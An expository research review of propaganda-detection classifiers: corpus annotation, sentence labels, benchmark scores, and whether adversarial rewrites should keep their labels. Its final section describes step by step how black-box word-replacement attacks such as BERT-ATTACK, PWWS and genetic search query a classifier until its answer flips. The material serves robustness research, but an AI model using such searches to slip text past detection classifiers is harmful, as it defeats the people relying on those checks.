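# Do propaganda classifiers detect techniques or vocabulary? Tests with replaced words, simplified text and paraphrase

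## What propaganda classifiers are trained to recognise

Propaganda is communication meant to steer people's opinions or actions towards an end its author has chosen in advance. Writers usually divide it into techniques. A propaganda technique is a rhetorical device, such as an insulting nickname or a false choice between two options, used to persuade in a particular stretch of text. The number of techniques varies between lists. Clyde Miller named seven in 1939, Anthony Weston's handbook on argument has at least 24, and Wikipedia's article listed 69 in 2019.

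A propaganda classifier is a program that categorises a text, usually as either containing a propaganda technique or not. Early classifiers judged whole articles, and their builders often labelled the training articles by the reputation of the outlet that published them. Since 2019, researchers have trained classifiers on sentences and phrases in which people have marked the techniques by hand. Many techniques rely on emotive words, so a classifier might do well by reacting to those words alone. Researchers can check for this by rewriting a sentence and seeing whether the classifier's output changes. How they should interpret a change depends on what the training labels represented.

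Five techniques illustrate the range, with examples that Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave their annotators for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*.

- **Loaded language** uses words with strong emotional connotations to influence the reader: "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting".
- **Name calling** pins on someone a label that the audience hates, fears or admires: "Republican congressweasels".
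- **Flag-waving** plays on national or group feeling to justify an action: "entering this war will make us have a better future in our country".
- **False dilemma**, or black-and-white fallacy in the annotators' guidelines, presents two options as the only ones, or in the extreme case just one: "There is no alternative to war".
- **Causal oversimplification** picks a single cause for something that had several, as in the claim that the Second World War would never have happened if France had not declared war on Germany.

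In the first two, the technique is in a word or two, while in the last, the words are ordinary and the technique is in what the sentence claims. Krishnamurthy, Gupta and Yang (2020), in *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, measured this difference roughly by scoring 1,043 marked fragments with a program that estimates the strength of emotions in a text. Loaded language correlated weakly with anger, fear and sadness (the highest correlation was 0.24, where 1 is perfect). False dilemma and causal oversimplification showed no significant correlation with any emotion, but there were only about twenty fragments of each, so the test could easily have missed a weak correlation.

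### The corpus and its annotators

Most English-language work on propaganda detection is based on one collection of news articles, which Da San Martino and his co-workers first published in 2019 and later extended for a competition. They took 451 articles from 48 outlets. Of these, 372 came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as propagandistic, including 133 from Freedom Outpost. The team included only techniques that a reader can judge from the text alone. This excluded card stacking, for example, because spotting it requires comparing an article with other sources.

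In preliminary trials, Da San Martino and colleagues noticed that ordinary readers tended not to recognise propaganda when they agreed with it, so they hired six professionals from the annotation company A Data Pro. Two annotators read each article independently and marked every span (a continuous stretch of characters) in which they found a technique. They then met with a third person, the consolidator, to agree on a final version. The whole job took 395 working hours.

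Even the professional annotators differed widely at first. The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a statistic that accounts for both the position of each span and the technique assigned to it, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Between annotators working independently, gamma was 0.24 for one pair and 0.28 for the other. When the researchers compared only the spans, it rose to just 0.30 and 0.34. So most disagreements were over passages that only one annotator had marked, and few were over which technique a passage used. The final version kept 5,921 of the 11,122 fragments that only one annotator had found. If those counts are comparable with the final total of 7,485, most of the labels in the corpus come from fragments that only one of two trained annotators had marked at first.

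The version in general use comes from *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), part of a yearly series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same data. It has 8,981 marked spans in 536 articles (371 for training, 75 for development and 90 for the final test). The organisers reduced the original eighteen classes to fourteen by merging the rarest techniques and dropping one, deliberate vagueness. They reported agreement of 0.6, which looks much better than the earlier figures because it compares each annotator with the final labels, which the annotators had helped to draw up.

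The organisers published the count of each technique in the 2020 release only as a bar chart. The 2019 release, which supplied the training and development articles, came with exact numbers. The counts below are from 2019, with the rare techniques combined as in 2020.

| Technique | What the annotators looked for | Spans | Share of all 7,485 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | words with strong emotional force | 2,547 | 34.0% | 24 |
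| Name calling | a hated, feared or admired label | 1,294 | 17.3% | 26 |
| Repetition | the same message again and again | 767 | 10.2% | 17 |
| Exaggeration, minimisation | making a thing larger or smaller than it is | 571 | 7.6% | 45 |
| Doubt | questioning someone's credibility | 562 | 7.5% | 123 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | stirring up anxiety about an alternative | 367 | 4.9% | 94 |
| Flag-waving | playing on national or group feeling | 330 | 4.4% | 62 |
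| Causal oversimplification | one cause where there were several | 233 | 3.1% | 121 |
| Slogans | a brief and striking phrase | 172 | 2.3% | 25 |
| Appeal to authority | true because an authority vouches for it | 169 | 2.3% | 131 |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | diverting attention from the actual argument | 139 | 1.9% | 97 |
| False dilemma | two options as the only ones | 134 | 1.8% | 98 |
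| Thought-terminating cliché | a stock phrase that closes discussion | 95 | 1.3% | 35 |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | right because popular, or wrong because hated groups like it | 83 | 1.1% | 96 |

Loaded language and name calling together make up 51% of the spans. The proportion was much the same in the 2020 development set, where Blaschke, Korniyenko and Tureski (2020), in *CyberWallE at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, found 30.6% loaded language and 17.2% name calling. The spans for both techniques are very short. A span of 24 characters is three or four words, while the average sentence in the corpus has 112 characters. Doubt, causal oversimplification and appeal to authority typically fill a sentence or more, but together they account for only 13% of the spans. Repetition ranks higher than it otherwise would because the annotators marked the first occurrence of a phrase as well as each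 later one.

### From marked spans to sentence labels

Because finding the exact span and naming its technique is hard for a program, many researchers have it decide only whether a sentence contains any technique. They get labels for this simpler task by converting the marked spans. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) did this in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* for BODEGA, a benchmark that measures how easily small changes to a text mislead a classifier. They split the 371 training articles, the only part with public labels, into sentences and labelled each sentence 1 (propaganda) if it overlapped any marked span and 0 otherwise. This produced 12,675 sentences for training, 3,320 for development and 416 for the attacks. Across all three sets, 29.42% of the sentences are positive.

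Converting marked spans to sentence labels discards most of what the annotators recorded. The labels no longer show where a span is or which technique it uses, so they don't distinguish an insult from a faulty argument. A thirty-word sentence in which only "childish" is marked gets the same label as a sentence that is one long false dilemma or one that contains five marked spans. When a span crosses a sentence boundary, both sentences are labelled positive, even if one contains only the end of the argument.

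Each sentence is also separated from the rest of its article, which matters most for repetition. In the guidelines' example, a passage from the "I have a dream" speech, the annotators marked every occurrence of "dream". A sentence containing the word is therefore labelled positive because of the sentences around it. Blaschke and colleagues measured the effect of missing context on a different task, naming the technique in a given fragment. With only the fragment as input, their model scored 0.12 on repetition (on a scale from 0 to 1). The score rose to 0.66 when they added the information that the fragment occurred elsewhere in the article. Red herrings and whataboutism are difficult for a similar reason, since a remark counts as a diversion only in relation to the topic under discussion.

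During training, a classifier receives each sentence with a single digit, 1 if the sentence was marked as containing a propaganda technique and 0 if not. The data doesn't show which word led to a 1, such as "childish" rather than "lawmaker". If certain politicians, countries or turns of phrase appear more often in positive sentences than in negative ones, the classifier can use them to predict the label just as well as it can use the technique. Some of the zeros are also presumably wrong, since one annotator or the other overlooked many spans.

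### How a classifier reaches its answer

A propaganda classifier usually starts as a language model that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Many of these experiments use BERT, whose basic English version has 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning trains such a model a little further on labelled examples, in this case sentences marked one or zero.

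The program first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token becomes a list of numbers (768 of them in basic BERT). The model then passes these lists through twelve layers, and in every layer each token's numbers change in response to the other tokens, so that "shouting" after "childish" ends up with different numbers from "shouting" after "heard". The marker in front takes part in this as well, and its final list stands for the sentence as a whole. A small last layer turns that list into two scores, s₁ for propaganda and s₀ for no propaganda, and a standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

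p = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁))

If p is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the answer is yes. During training, the computer repeatedly compares p with the correct label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, without ever being given a definition of propaganda.

Because of the threshold, a gradual change in the score can abruptly change the answer. In the BODEGA experiments, Przybyła and colleagues report that one classifier assigned a 94.76% probability of propaganda to a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left", which annotators had also labelled as propaganda. After an automatic attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" but kept the word "hysteria", the same classifier classified the sentence as not propaganda, with a probability of 54.65%. The probability of propaganda had fallen to about 45%, not far below the threshold.

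To use a prompted model, the user asks a general-purpose chatbot such as GPT-5 to identify propaganda techniques, perhaps supplying definitions, and reads the reply. Because the model has not been specially trained on the labelled sentences, it has had less chance to pick up patterns peculiar to one corpus or to learn what its annotators counted as propaganda techniques.

To grade either kind, researchers use two proportions. Precision is the share of the flagged sentences that really are positive. Recall is the share of the positive sentences that the classifier flagged. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

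F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Da San Martino and colleagues trained a BERT classifier in 2019 to answer the yes-or-no question. Its precision was 0.632 and its recall 0.532, which gives an F1 of 0.577. For every hundred positive sentences, it found 53 and wrongly flagged about 31 negative ones. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.610.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. On the BODEGA sentences, a program that always answered no would be right 71% of the time but would never find any propaganda. An F1 well above zero also means little by itself. In the 2019 test set, where 24% of the sentences were positive, a program that always answered yes scored 0.386. BODEGA has a larger share of positives, so the same program would score about 0.45 there, which is the baseline for judging F1 scores on that dataset.

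### How well detectors do now

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of whether classifiers can tell if a sentence contains propaganda. It uses a new corpus of Arabic and English news sentences. The English part draws on 347 articles, and 28% of its sentences are labelled as propaganda. The paper reports macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for "propaganda" and "no propaganda". A classifier that always answers "no propaganda" would score 0.419 on the English part, because its F1 is high for that class and zero for the other.

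Prompted without any examples, GPT-5 scored 0.657, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.673, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, 0.683. A model of the same size as Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.735 after Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned it on their labels. That gain of about 0.05 is modest for some 19,000 English training sentences and nearly as many Arabic ones, and 0.735 is still some way from reliable. Scores generally fell when the researchers asked for the technique, and again when they asked for the exact span.

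Researchers also still use the old SemEval articles. In the 2020 competition, the best system for naming the technique in an already marked fragment had an F1 of 0.621. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave their models the whole article and asked which of the fourteen techniques occurred anywhere in it. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 0.632, and Gemini Flash 2.5, the best of the prompted models, scored 0.636. The paper presents these figures as a new record on the task, but the 2020 task was different, so it is hard to say how much progress there has been.

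The results for single techniques are more informative. The first column of scores in the table gives the 2020 test results of Blaschke and her co-authors, whose system came eighth out of 31.

| Technique | Naming a marked fragment, 2020: Blaschke and colleagues | Finding it in an article, GPT-4o: Creanga and colleagues | Finding it in an article, Gemini Flash 2.5: Creanga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
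| Loaded language | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Name calling | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Repetition | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Exaggeration, minimisation | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Doubt | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Flag-waving | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Slogans | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
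| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| False dilemma | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Classifiers consistently score highest on loaded language and name calling. I would not read much into the 0.95 for loaded language, though, because most articles contain it. Judging from the reported average of 6.7 loaded-language spans per article, about 380 of the 451 articles in the 2019 corpus contain the technique, so a program that always answered yes would score about 0.91. Llama 3, the weakest model in the comparison, scored 0.84 on loaded language and no more than 0.14 on any other technique.

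Neither model in the table scores above 0.46 on causal oversimplification, false dilemma, appeal to authority or the diversions. These are the techniques that depend on an argument, but they are also the rare ones, and the scores alone don't show which explains the weakness. *Fine-Grained Sentence-Level Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (Eren, Shakeel and Sharma, 2026), which fine-tuned BERT and a close relative on single sentences, also reports trouble with several rare techniques and attributes it to the small number of training examples. The weakness matters little for the yes-or-no question, since many positive sentences are simple cases of loaded language.

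Fine-tuned models have also kept an advantage outside English news. In *Transformer-Based Detection of Propaganda Techniques in a Low-Resource Language*, Rizgelienė, Zaranka, Korvel and colleagues (2026) trained a Lithuanian model that beat a prompted GPT-5.3 on most of ten techniques. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) used just 210 training examples to fine-tune models on English tweets about the war in Ukraine. The F1 score for sorting tweets into broad categories of intent, which gives common categories more weight, rose from 0.483 to 0.685 for Qwen3-14B but only from 0.554 to 0.562 for Phi-4.

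Classifiers fall short of a perfect score partly because people disagree about the labels. On the English part of *ProBel*, agreement between individual annotators and the final labels was 0.535, so even a careful human reader would not score 1 against them.

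## When a rewritten sentence should keep its label

A rewritten sentence should keep its propaganda label only if it still contains a propaganda technique. If annotators marked only the word "hysteria" in the sentence about "the hysteria of the left", a classifier is right to stop flagging the sentence when someone changes that word to "reaction". But if someone changes "war" to "armed conflict" in the guidelines' example of a false dilemma, "There is no alternative to war", the classifier should still flag it, because the sentence still presents one option as the only one.

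An edit is label-preserving if a careful annotator would give the text the same label afterwards. Adversarial examples are texts altered to change a classifier's answer while supposedly keeping the meaning. They expose a mistake only if the edit was label-preserving, and an edit to propaganda can change the correct label even when it keeps the meaning.

### Two senses of "same meaning"

Deciding whether a rewritten sentence should keep its label is hard partly because an expression has both a denotation (what it refers to) and a connotation (the attitudes and associations it carries). *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two phrases in its title refer to the same people but differ clearly in connotation. A reporter can likewise call the same group of politicians "progressives" or "radicals". The idea that meaning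 has more than one component goes back to Gottlob Frege, who in 1892 distinguished what an expression refers to from how it presents it.

"Keeping the meaning" can be a weak or a strong requirement. The weak one preserves only denotation, so an editor may replace "illegal aliens" with "undocumented workers", and the loaded language may disappear. The strong one also preserves connotation, which rules out that replacement, and loaded language should normally survive any edits it allows. Anyone testing whether a classifier depends on emotive words needs the weak requirement, because the test has to remove the emotion, but the old label may then no longer be correct.

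Automatic measures of similarity don't settle whether a rewritten sentence should keep its label, because they can partly reflect political slant as well as subject matter. Webson and colleagues trained word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed for each word from the words around it, on 3.2 million sentences of partisan news. Among the ten nearest neighbours of strongly partisan words, an average of 66% were words used mostly by outlets of the same political leaning. The figure fell to 40% when they trained a second model to remove connotation.

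These were simple vectors, and the numbers don't transfer directly to newer measures. BODEGA's semantic score, for instance, comes from a model designed to grade machine translations and similar output. But it is still a single number between 0 and 1, so a slightly lower score could mean a small change in either the facts or the tone.

### What carries each technique

The sorting below groups the fourteen techniques by what must remain in a sentence for the label to apply. It is a judgement based on the definitions that Da San Martino and colleagues published with the 2020 corpus. The annotators did not record this information.

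| Technique | Carried by | What has to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | words | a word or phrase with strong emotional force |
| Name calling | words | the hated, feared or admired label |
| Repetition | words | the recurring word or message, often in other sentences |
| Slogans | words | the brief and striking phrasing |
| Thought-terminating cliché | words | the stock phrase, such as "It is what it is" |
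| Doubt | argument | a challenge to someone's credibility, as in "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" |
| Causal oversimplification | argument | the claim that there was a single cause |
| Appeal to authority | argument | an authority's word as the only support |
| False dilemma | argument | the restriction to two options or one |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | argument | the move away from the point at issue |
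| Exaggeration, minimisation | mixed | an inflated word ("unbelievable intelligence") or a claim that plays something down ("we were just playing") |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | mixed | a threat, which may depend on an alarming word such as "terrorists" |
| Flag-waving | mixed | an appeal to the group, through a word such as "patriotism" or a promise about the country's future |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | mixed | for bandwagon, the appeal to numbers; for reductio ad Hitlerum, the link to a hated group |

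In the 2019 counts, 65% of the marked spans use techniques carried by words, 17% use techniques carried by argument, and 18% use mixed techniques. The grouping of some techniques is debatable. The organisers of a 2023 competition sorted a longer list of 23 techniques under six headings, which *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Falk, Eichel and Piccirilli, 2023) reproduces. One heading, "manipulative wording", includes exaggeration along with loaded language and repetition. Moving exaggeration to the group carried by words would raise that group's share to 73%.

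The type of edit also matters. Replacing emotive words with neutral ones mainly affects labels for loaded language and name calling. "It is what it is" has no emotive word to replace, but paraphrasing it as "Circumstances are fixed" removes the cliché. If a word occurs in only two sentences of an article and an editor changes one occurrence, the unedited sentence may also lose its repetition label.

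### Four sentences, before and after

These invented sentences show what a neutral rewrite can do to the correct label. All four start with a label of 1.

| Original | Neutral rewrite | Technique before | Technique after | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council rammed through its disgraceful parking charge. | The council approved its parking charge. | loaded language | none | 0 |
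| The high street is empty for one reason: the parking charge. | The high street has few shoppers for one reason: the parking fee. | causal oversimplification | causal oversimplification | 1 |
| Our spineless mayor must scrap the charge or watch every shop close. | The mayor must withdraw the charge or see every shop close. | loaded language, false dilemma | false dilemma | 1 |
| Let the night buses run and nobody on this street will be safe. | If the night buses run, this street may become less safe. | appeal to fear | arguable | open |

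The night bus sentence is hard to label because the definition of appeal to fear requires an attempt to instil anxiety or panic about an alternative. The rewrite still warns of a danger, but calmly. It also makes a weaker claim than the original, since "may become less safe" allows that the street could stay safe. Two careful annotators could disagree about the label, and a researcher who scored the classifier's answer without asking annotators would be guessing.

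### Right and wrong reactions

Judging a classifier's reaction to an edit requires knowing whether the correct label changed and whether the classifier's answer changed. If its answer to the original sentence was correct, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The label should stay** | correct | error: reacting to a harmless edit |
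| **The label should change** | error: missing a real change | correct |

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call texts that cause the two errors "fickle" and "obstinate" adversarial examples. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer to a text x, O(x) the true label, and x′ the edited text:

- Reacting to a harmless edit: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- Missing a real change: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x)

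In one of their examples of a missed change, a model judged whether two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems were duplicates. After the researchers changed "difference" to "sameness" in one question, the model still gave a 97.6% probability that the two were duplicates.

Most published attacks on text classifiers search for edits that change the answer, so they can't find missed changes at all. Their success rates also combine the two outcomes in the right-hand column of the table, one of which is correct behaviour. To separate them, a researcher has to know how many of the successful edits preserved the label:

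share of texts with a harmless-edit error = share with a changed answer × share of those whose label should have stayed

For example, if an attack changed the answer for 80% of sentences, and a quarter of those edits had removed the only technique, the error rate would be 60%. The calculation again assumes that the original answers were correct. Przybyła and colleagues count any change of answer as a success in what they call an untargeted attack, even if the change corrects a mistake. Their targeted attacks avoid this by using only propaganda sentences that the classifier had already flagged.

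Checking whether a classifier misses real changes requires a different test, in which small edits deliberately change the correct label. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes several studies that do this for other tasks. The parking charge sentence could be used to test propaganda classifiers in the same way. If a classifier still labels the sentence positive after the rewrite has removed "rammed through" and "disgraceful", it has missed a real change.

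A classifier that does well on one test may still do badly on the other. One that answered yes to everything would never change its answer after a harmless edit, but it would miss every edit that changed the correct label. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained BERT to withstand synonym replacements on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the rate for antonym attacks, which try to change the correct label without changing the model's answer, rose from 56% to 63%.

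### Sentences with more than one technique

In the table of outcomes, an edit either removes what earned the label or leaves it alone. The sentence about the spineless mayor fits neither case exactly, because the rewrite removes the loaded language but keeps the false dilemma. Its technique labels should therefore change, but the correct yes-or-no label is still 1.

Sentences with more than one technique are common enough to matter. The annotation guidelines label "either we go to war or we will perish" as both an appeal to fear and a false dilemma. In the 2020 test set, merging overlapping spans reduces their number from 1,790 to 1,405. *UTMN at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Mikhalkova, Ganzherli and colleagues, 2020) found that most pairs of techniques rarely overlap, but that doubt overlaps with loaded language and name calling more often than its frequency would suggest. Overlap counts understate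 how often techniques share a sentence, because two spans can be in the same sentence without touching, as "spineless" and the false dilemma could be.

A yes-or-no classifier that still outputs 1 for the rewritten mayor sentence is correct, but it might be responding to the argument or to some other word. A switch to 0 is an error that suggests the classifier relied on "spineless". Sentences that combine an insult with a faulty argument are therefore especially useful for testing, provided that the annotators marked both. If they marked only the insult, a tester using their annotations would wrongly conclude that the label should change.

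Recording the name of a technique helps only if the data allow more than one per sentence. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) simplified the task by keeping only the first technique in each sentence and breaking ties at random. In data prepared that way, the mayor sentence might be labeled only as loaded language, with no sign that another technique would survive the rewrite.

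### Do adversarial examples keep their meaning?

Several teams have checked whether the edits in published attacks preserve meaning, though on tasks other than propaganda. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and the Genetic Attack, two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. The classifiers sorted film and business reviews into positive and negative. People saw each original with its altered version and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning. The paper proposed an average of 4 as the minimum, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Genetic Attack 2.70.

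In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. The new label is reasonable, since the rewritten sentence calls the film baffling and sappy. In another case, "Skip the film" became "Skip the films" and the label went from negative to positive. A success rate counts both cases equally, although the classifier was clearly wrong only in the second.

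Earlier studies reported that people mostly found the altered texts faithful to the originals. Morris and colleagues attribute such results partly to the question raters were asked, because people asked to rate "similarity" may give a high score to two sentences that differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning.

A stricter version of TextFooler accepted a replacement only if the new word and the new sentence were both very close to the originals on automatic similarity measures, and it rejected replacements that introduced grammatical errors. Human ratings rose to about 4, but far fewer attacks succeeded.

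| Reviews | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Much of the apparent weakness of these classifiers therefore came from edits that people didn't accept as faithful. The drop of more than 70 percentage points probably overstates how much, because a strict filter also rejects some faithful edits that would have changed the classifier's label. The stricter attack still succeeded on 5% to 14% of the reviews.

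Other work supports this. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and that Przybyła and colleagues also used on propaganda sentences. The texts were news items to be classified by topic. Only 20% of the new words were synonyms of the original in the sense it had in the sentence. Another 75% were synonyms in some other sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". A program determined the senses, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers compared original and replacement words from several attacks. For every attack, they tended to disagree that the new word preserved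 the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) restricted synonym replacements by part of speech, fluency and sentence similarity, and a user study confirmed that the remaining edits preserved the labels on the paper's tasks. For loaded language, a filter would also need to check that the replacement keeps the original word's connotation. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can keep the meaning of a sentence and still change its correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that separates Early Modern English from Modern English.

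### Measuring what should survive a rewrite

Another approach is to name the property a rewrite should preserve and measure it directly. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2022) defines a property p as invariant under a transformation t, such as translation or paraphrase, if p(a) = p(t(a)) for every text a. Its suggested properties include topic, sentiment and the writer's apparent age and gender. By this definition, false dilemma should be invariant under a neutral rewrite, but loaded language should not.

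The test uses texts already labeled for the property. A classifier predicts the property for the original and transformed versions, and the researchers compare both sets of predictions with the true labels. If the predictions are off by a similar amount both times, the classifier is biased. If they shift after the transformation, the transformation has probably changed the property. In one experiment, men had written 52% of a set of Italian reviews. A classifier estimated 56% from the originals and 64% from their English translations, so translation made the writers seem more male. Translation from Spanish to English, by contrast, preserved sentiment.

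The experiment closest to propaganda used English tweets labelled for hate speech. The classifier found far fewer hateful tweets after automatic paraphrasing. The paraphrase of one tweet, "Savage Indians living up to their reputation", dropped "Savage" from the start. Bianchi and colleagues describe this paraphrase as weaker but still biased.

If a classifier no longer calls that tweet hateful, the result doesn't show whether the paraphrase removed the hatefulness or the classifier had relied on "Savage" and missed the prejudice that remained. Using a propaganda classifier to check whether a rewrite preserved a technique would be circular for the same reason, so human readers need to do the checking. The comparison is also between overall proportions, which can stay constant while errors in opposite directions cancel out.

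### The assumption that similar text keeps its label

Przybyła and colleagues say they assume in BODEGA that an altered text keeps its label if it is very similar to the original, because people would otherwise have to relabel the altered texts in every evaluation. So when an altered text changes the classifier's answer, the BODEGA score rises in proportion to the text's similarity to the original, without any check that the text still uses the technique. They describe the problem as open and suggest an annotation study to find out which changes people accept.

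The assumption is weakest for short spans in long sentences. The sentence about "the hysteria of the left" has 131 characters. Changing "hysteria" to "reaction" alters only eight of them, so the character similarity is still 0.94, but the edit may have removed the sentence's only technique. When a false dilemma fills the whole sentence, a similarity of 0.94 is much better evidence that the label still applies.

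The BODEGA team inspected by hand the twenty highest-scoring propaganda examples from one attack on their smallest classifier and judged how far each differed from the original. Ten had the same meaning, five had small typographical changes, four had grammatical changes and one had a slight change of meaning. In one example, the classifier changed its answer when "homes" became "houses" in a report of hurricane damage, which is plainly an error. But the team chose the examples for their high similarity to the originals, so they are weak evidence about the rest. The team also assessed changes in meaning, not whether a technique remained.

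There appears to be no published study in which annotators relabelled propaganda sentences after an attack had altered them, although a limited search could have missed one. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports a related check on factual claims rewritten using 23 persuasion techniques. An annotator judged 690 rewritten claims, thirty per technique, as true, false or impossible to decide. The researchers dropped eight techniques because no more than 80% of their claims had kept the original verdict. For the other fifteen, 90% had kept it. This is reassuring about truth but not about technique labels, because a claim can stay true while gaining or losing loaded language.

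Falk and colleagues came closer to the missing relabelling study. They created paraphrases by machine-translating news paragraphs into another language and back, then asked one volunteer per language whether the original technique was still present. Loaded language mostly survived in German but not in English or French. In a related translation test, the volunteers also judged six unaltered paragraphs per language. In German, they missed over 70% of the cases of loaded language that the official annotators had marked, and in English they found none of the slogans. These percentages are very rough because there were so few paragraphs. Still, if a volunteer can't find a technique in the original text, their judgment can't show that a paraphrase removed it. A proper relabelling study would therefore need several trained annotators and unaltered sentences mixed with the altered ones.

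## Replacing single words

A word-replacement attack swaps single words in a sentence for similar ones until a classifier changes its answer. On propaganda sentences, the better attacks succeed about three times in four. They choose words whose replacement lowers the classifier's score, whether or not those words are emotive. They may also try dozens or hundreds of versions of a sentence, so an ordinary edit would change the answer far less often.

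### How the search works

The program running the attack can't see inside the tested classifier. It submits a text and gets back an answer with a probability, and each such request counts as one query. A typical attack has four steps:

1. Hide each word in turn and record how far the probability of the original answer falls.
2. Take the word with the largest fall and list possible substitutes.
3. Try the substitutes in the sentence. If one changes the answer, stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the probability most.
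4. Move on to the next most important word, and give up once too much of the sentence has changed.

For the first step, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, define the importance of a word w in a sentence S as

I(w) = o(S) − o(S with w hidden)

where o is the classifier's score for the correct answer. The same subtraction works with probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives "The council rammed through its disgraceful parking charge" a 0.90 probability of being propaganda. If the probability is 0.60 with "disgraceful" hidden and 0.85 with "council" hidden, the importance of the two words is 0.30 and 0.05, and the search starts with "disgraceful". In another sentence it might start with a politician's name or a preposition, because nothing in the procedure refers to emotion.

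The Genetic attack, described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), picks words at random instead of ranking them, favouring those with many close neighbours in meaning. It produces a population of differently altered copies of the text. The copies that come closest to changing the classifier's answer are the most likely to become parents. Each new copy takes each word from one of two parents and then receives one more replacement. This finds combinations of swaps that a word-by-word search would miss, but it needs many more queries. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a newer genetic search that takes its replacements from word vectors.

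### Where the substitutes come from

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, a program that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a thesaurus that groups English words into sets, one for each sense of a word. PWWS chooses which words to replace first by combining each word's importance with the replacement's effect on the classifier's probability. It doesn't check which sense the sentence needs, which is why Chiang and Lee found that three quarters of its replacements were synonyms in the wrong sense.

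The Genetic attack finds candidate replacements by taking the original word's nearest neighbours among word vectors. Ordinary vectors often place opposites close together because opposites tend to occur in the same contexts. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, looked up the fifteen nearest neighbours of the Ukrainian word for "good" and found "not good" and "bad" among them. To avoid this problem, Alzantot and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. They then used a language model to discard neighbours that didn't fit the surrounding words.

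BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The suggestions usually suit the context but may not be synonyms. The published method removes opposites only when the task is to classify sentiment, so it would not remove them for propaganda sentences.

Chiang and Lee also counted how many of the words offered by two of these sources are synonyms in the right sense. They collected thirty candidates from each source for every word that an attack had replaced in a set of news items. The adjusted word vectors supplied 0.22 synonyms per word on average. BERT supplied 0.14 with the original word visible and 0.08 with it hidden. At least 27 of the thirty candidates were neither synonyms, nor opposites, nor other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee used WordNet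 to identify synonyms, which is a strict standard, but a looser one would still have excluded most of the candidates.

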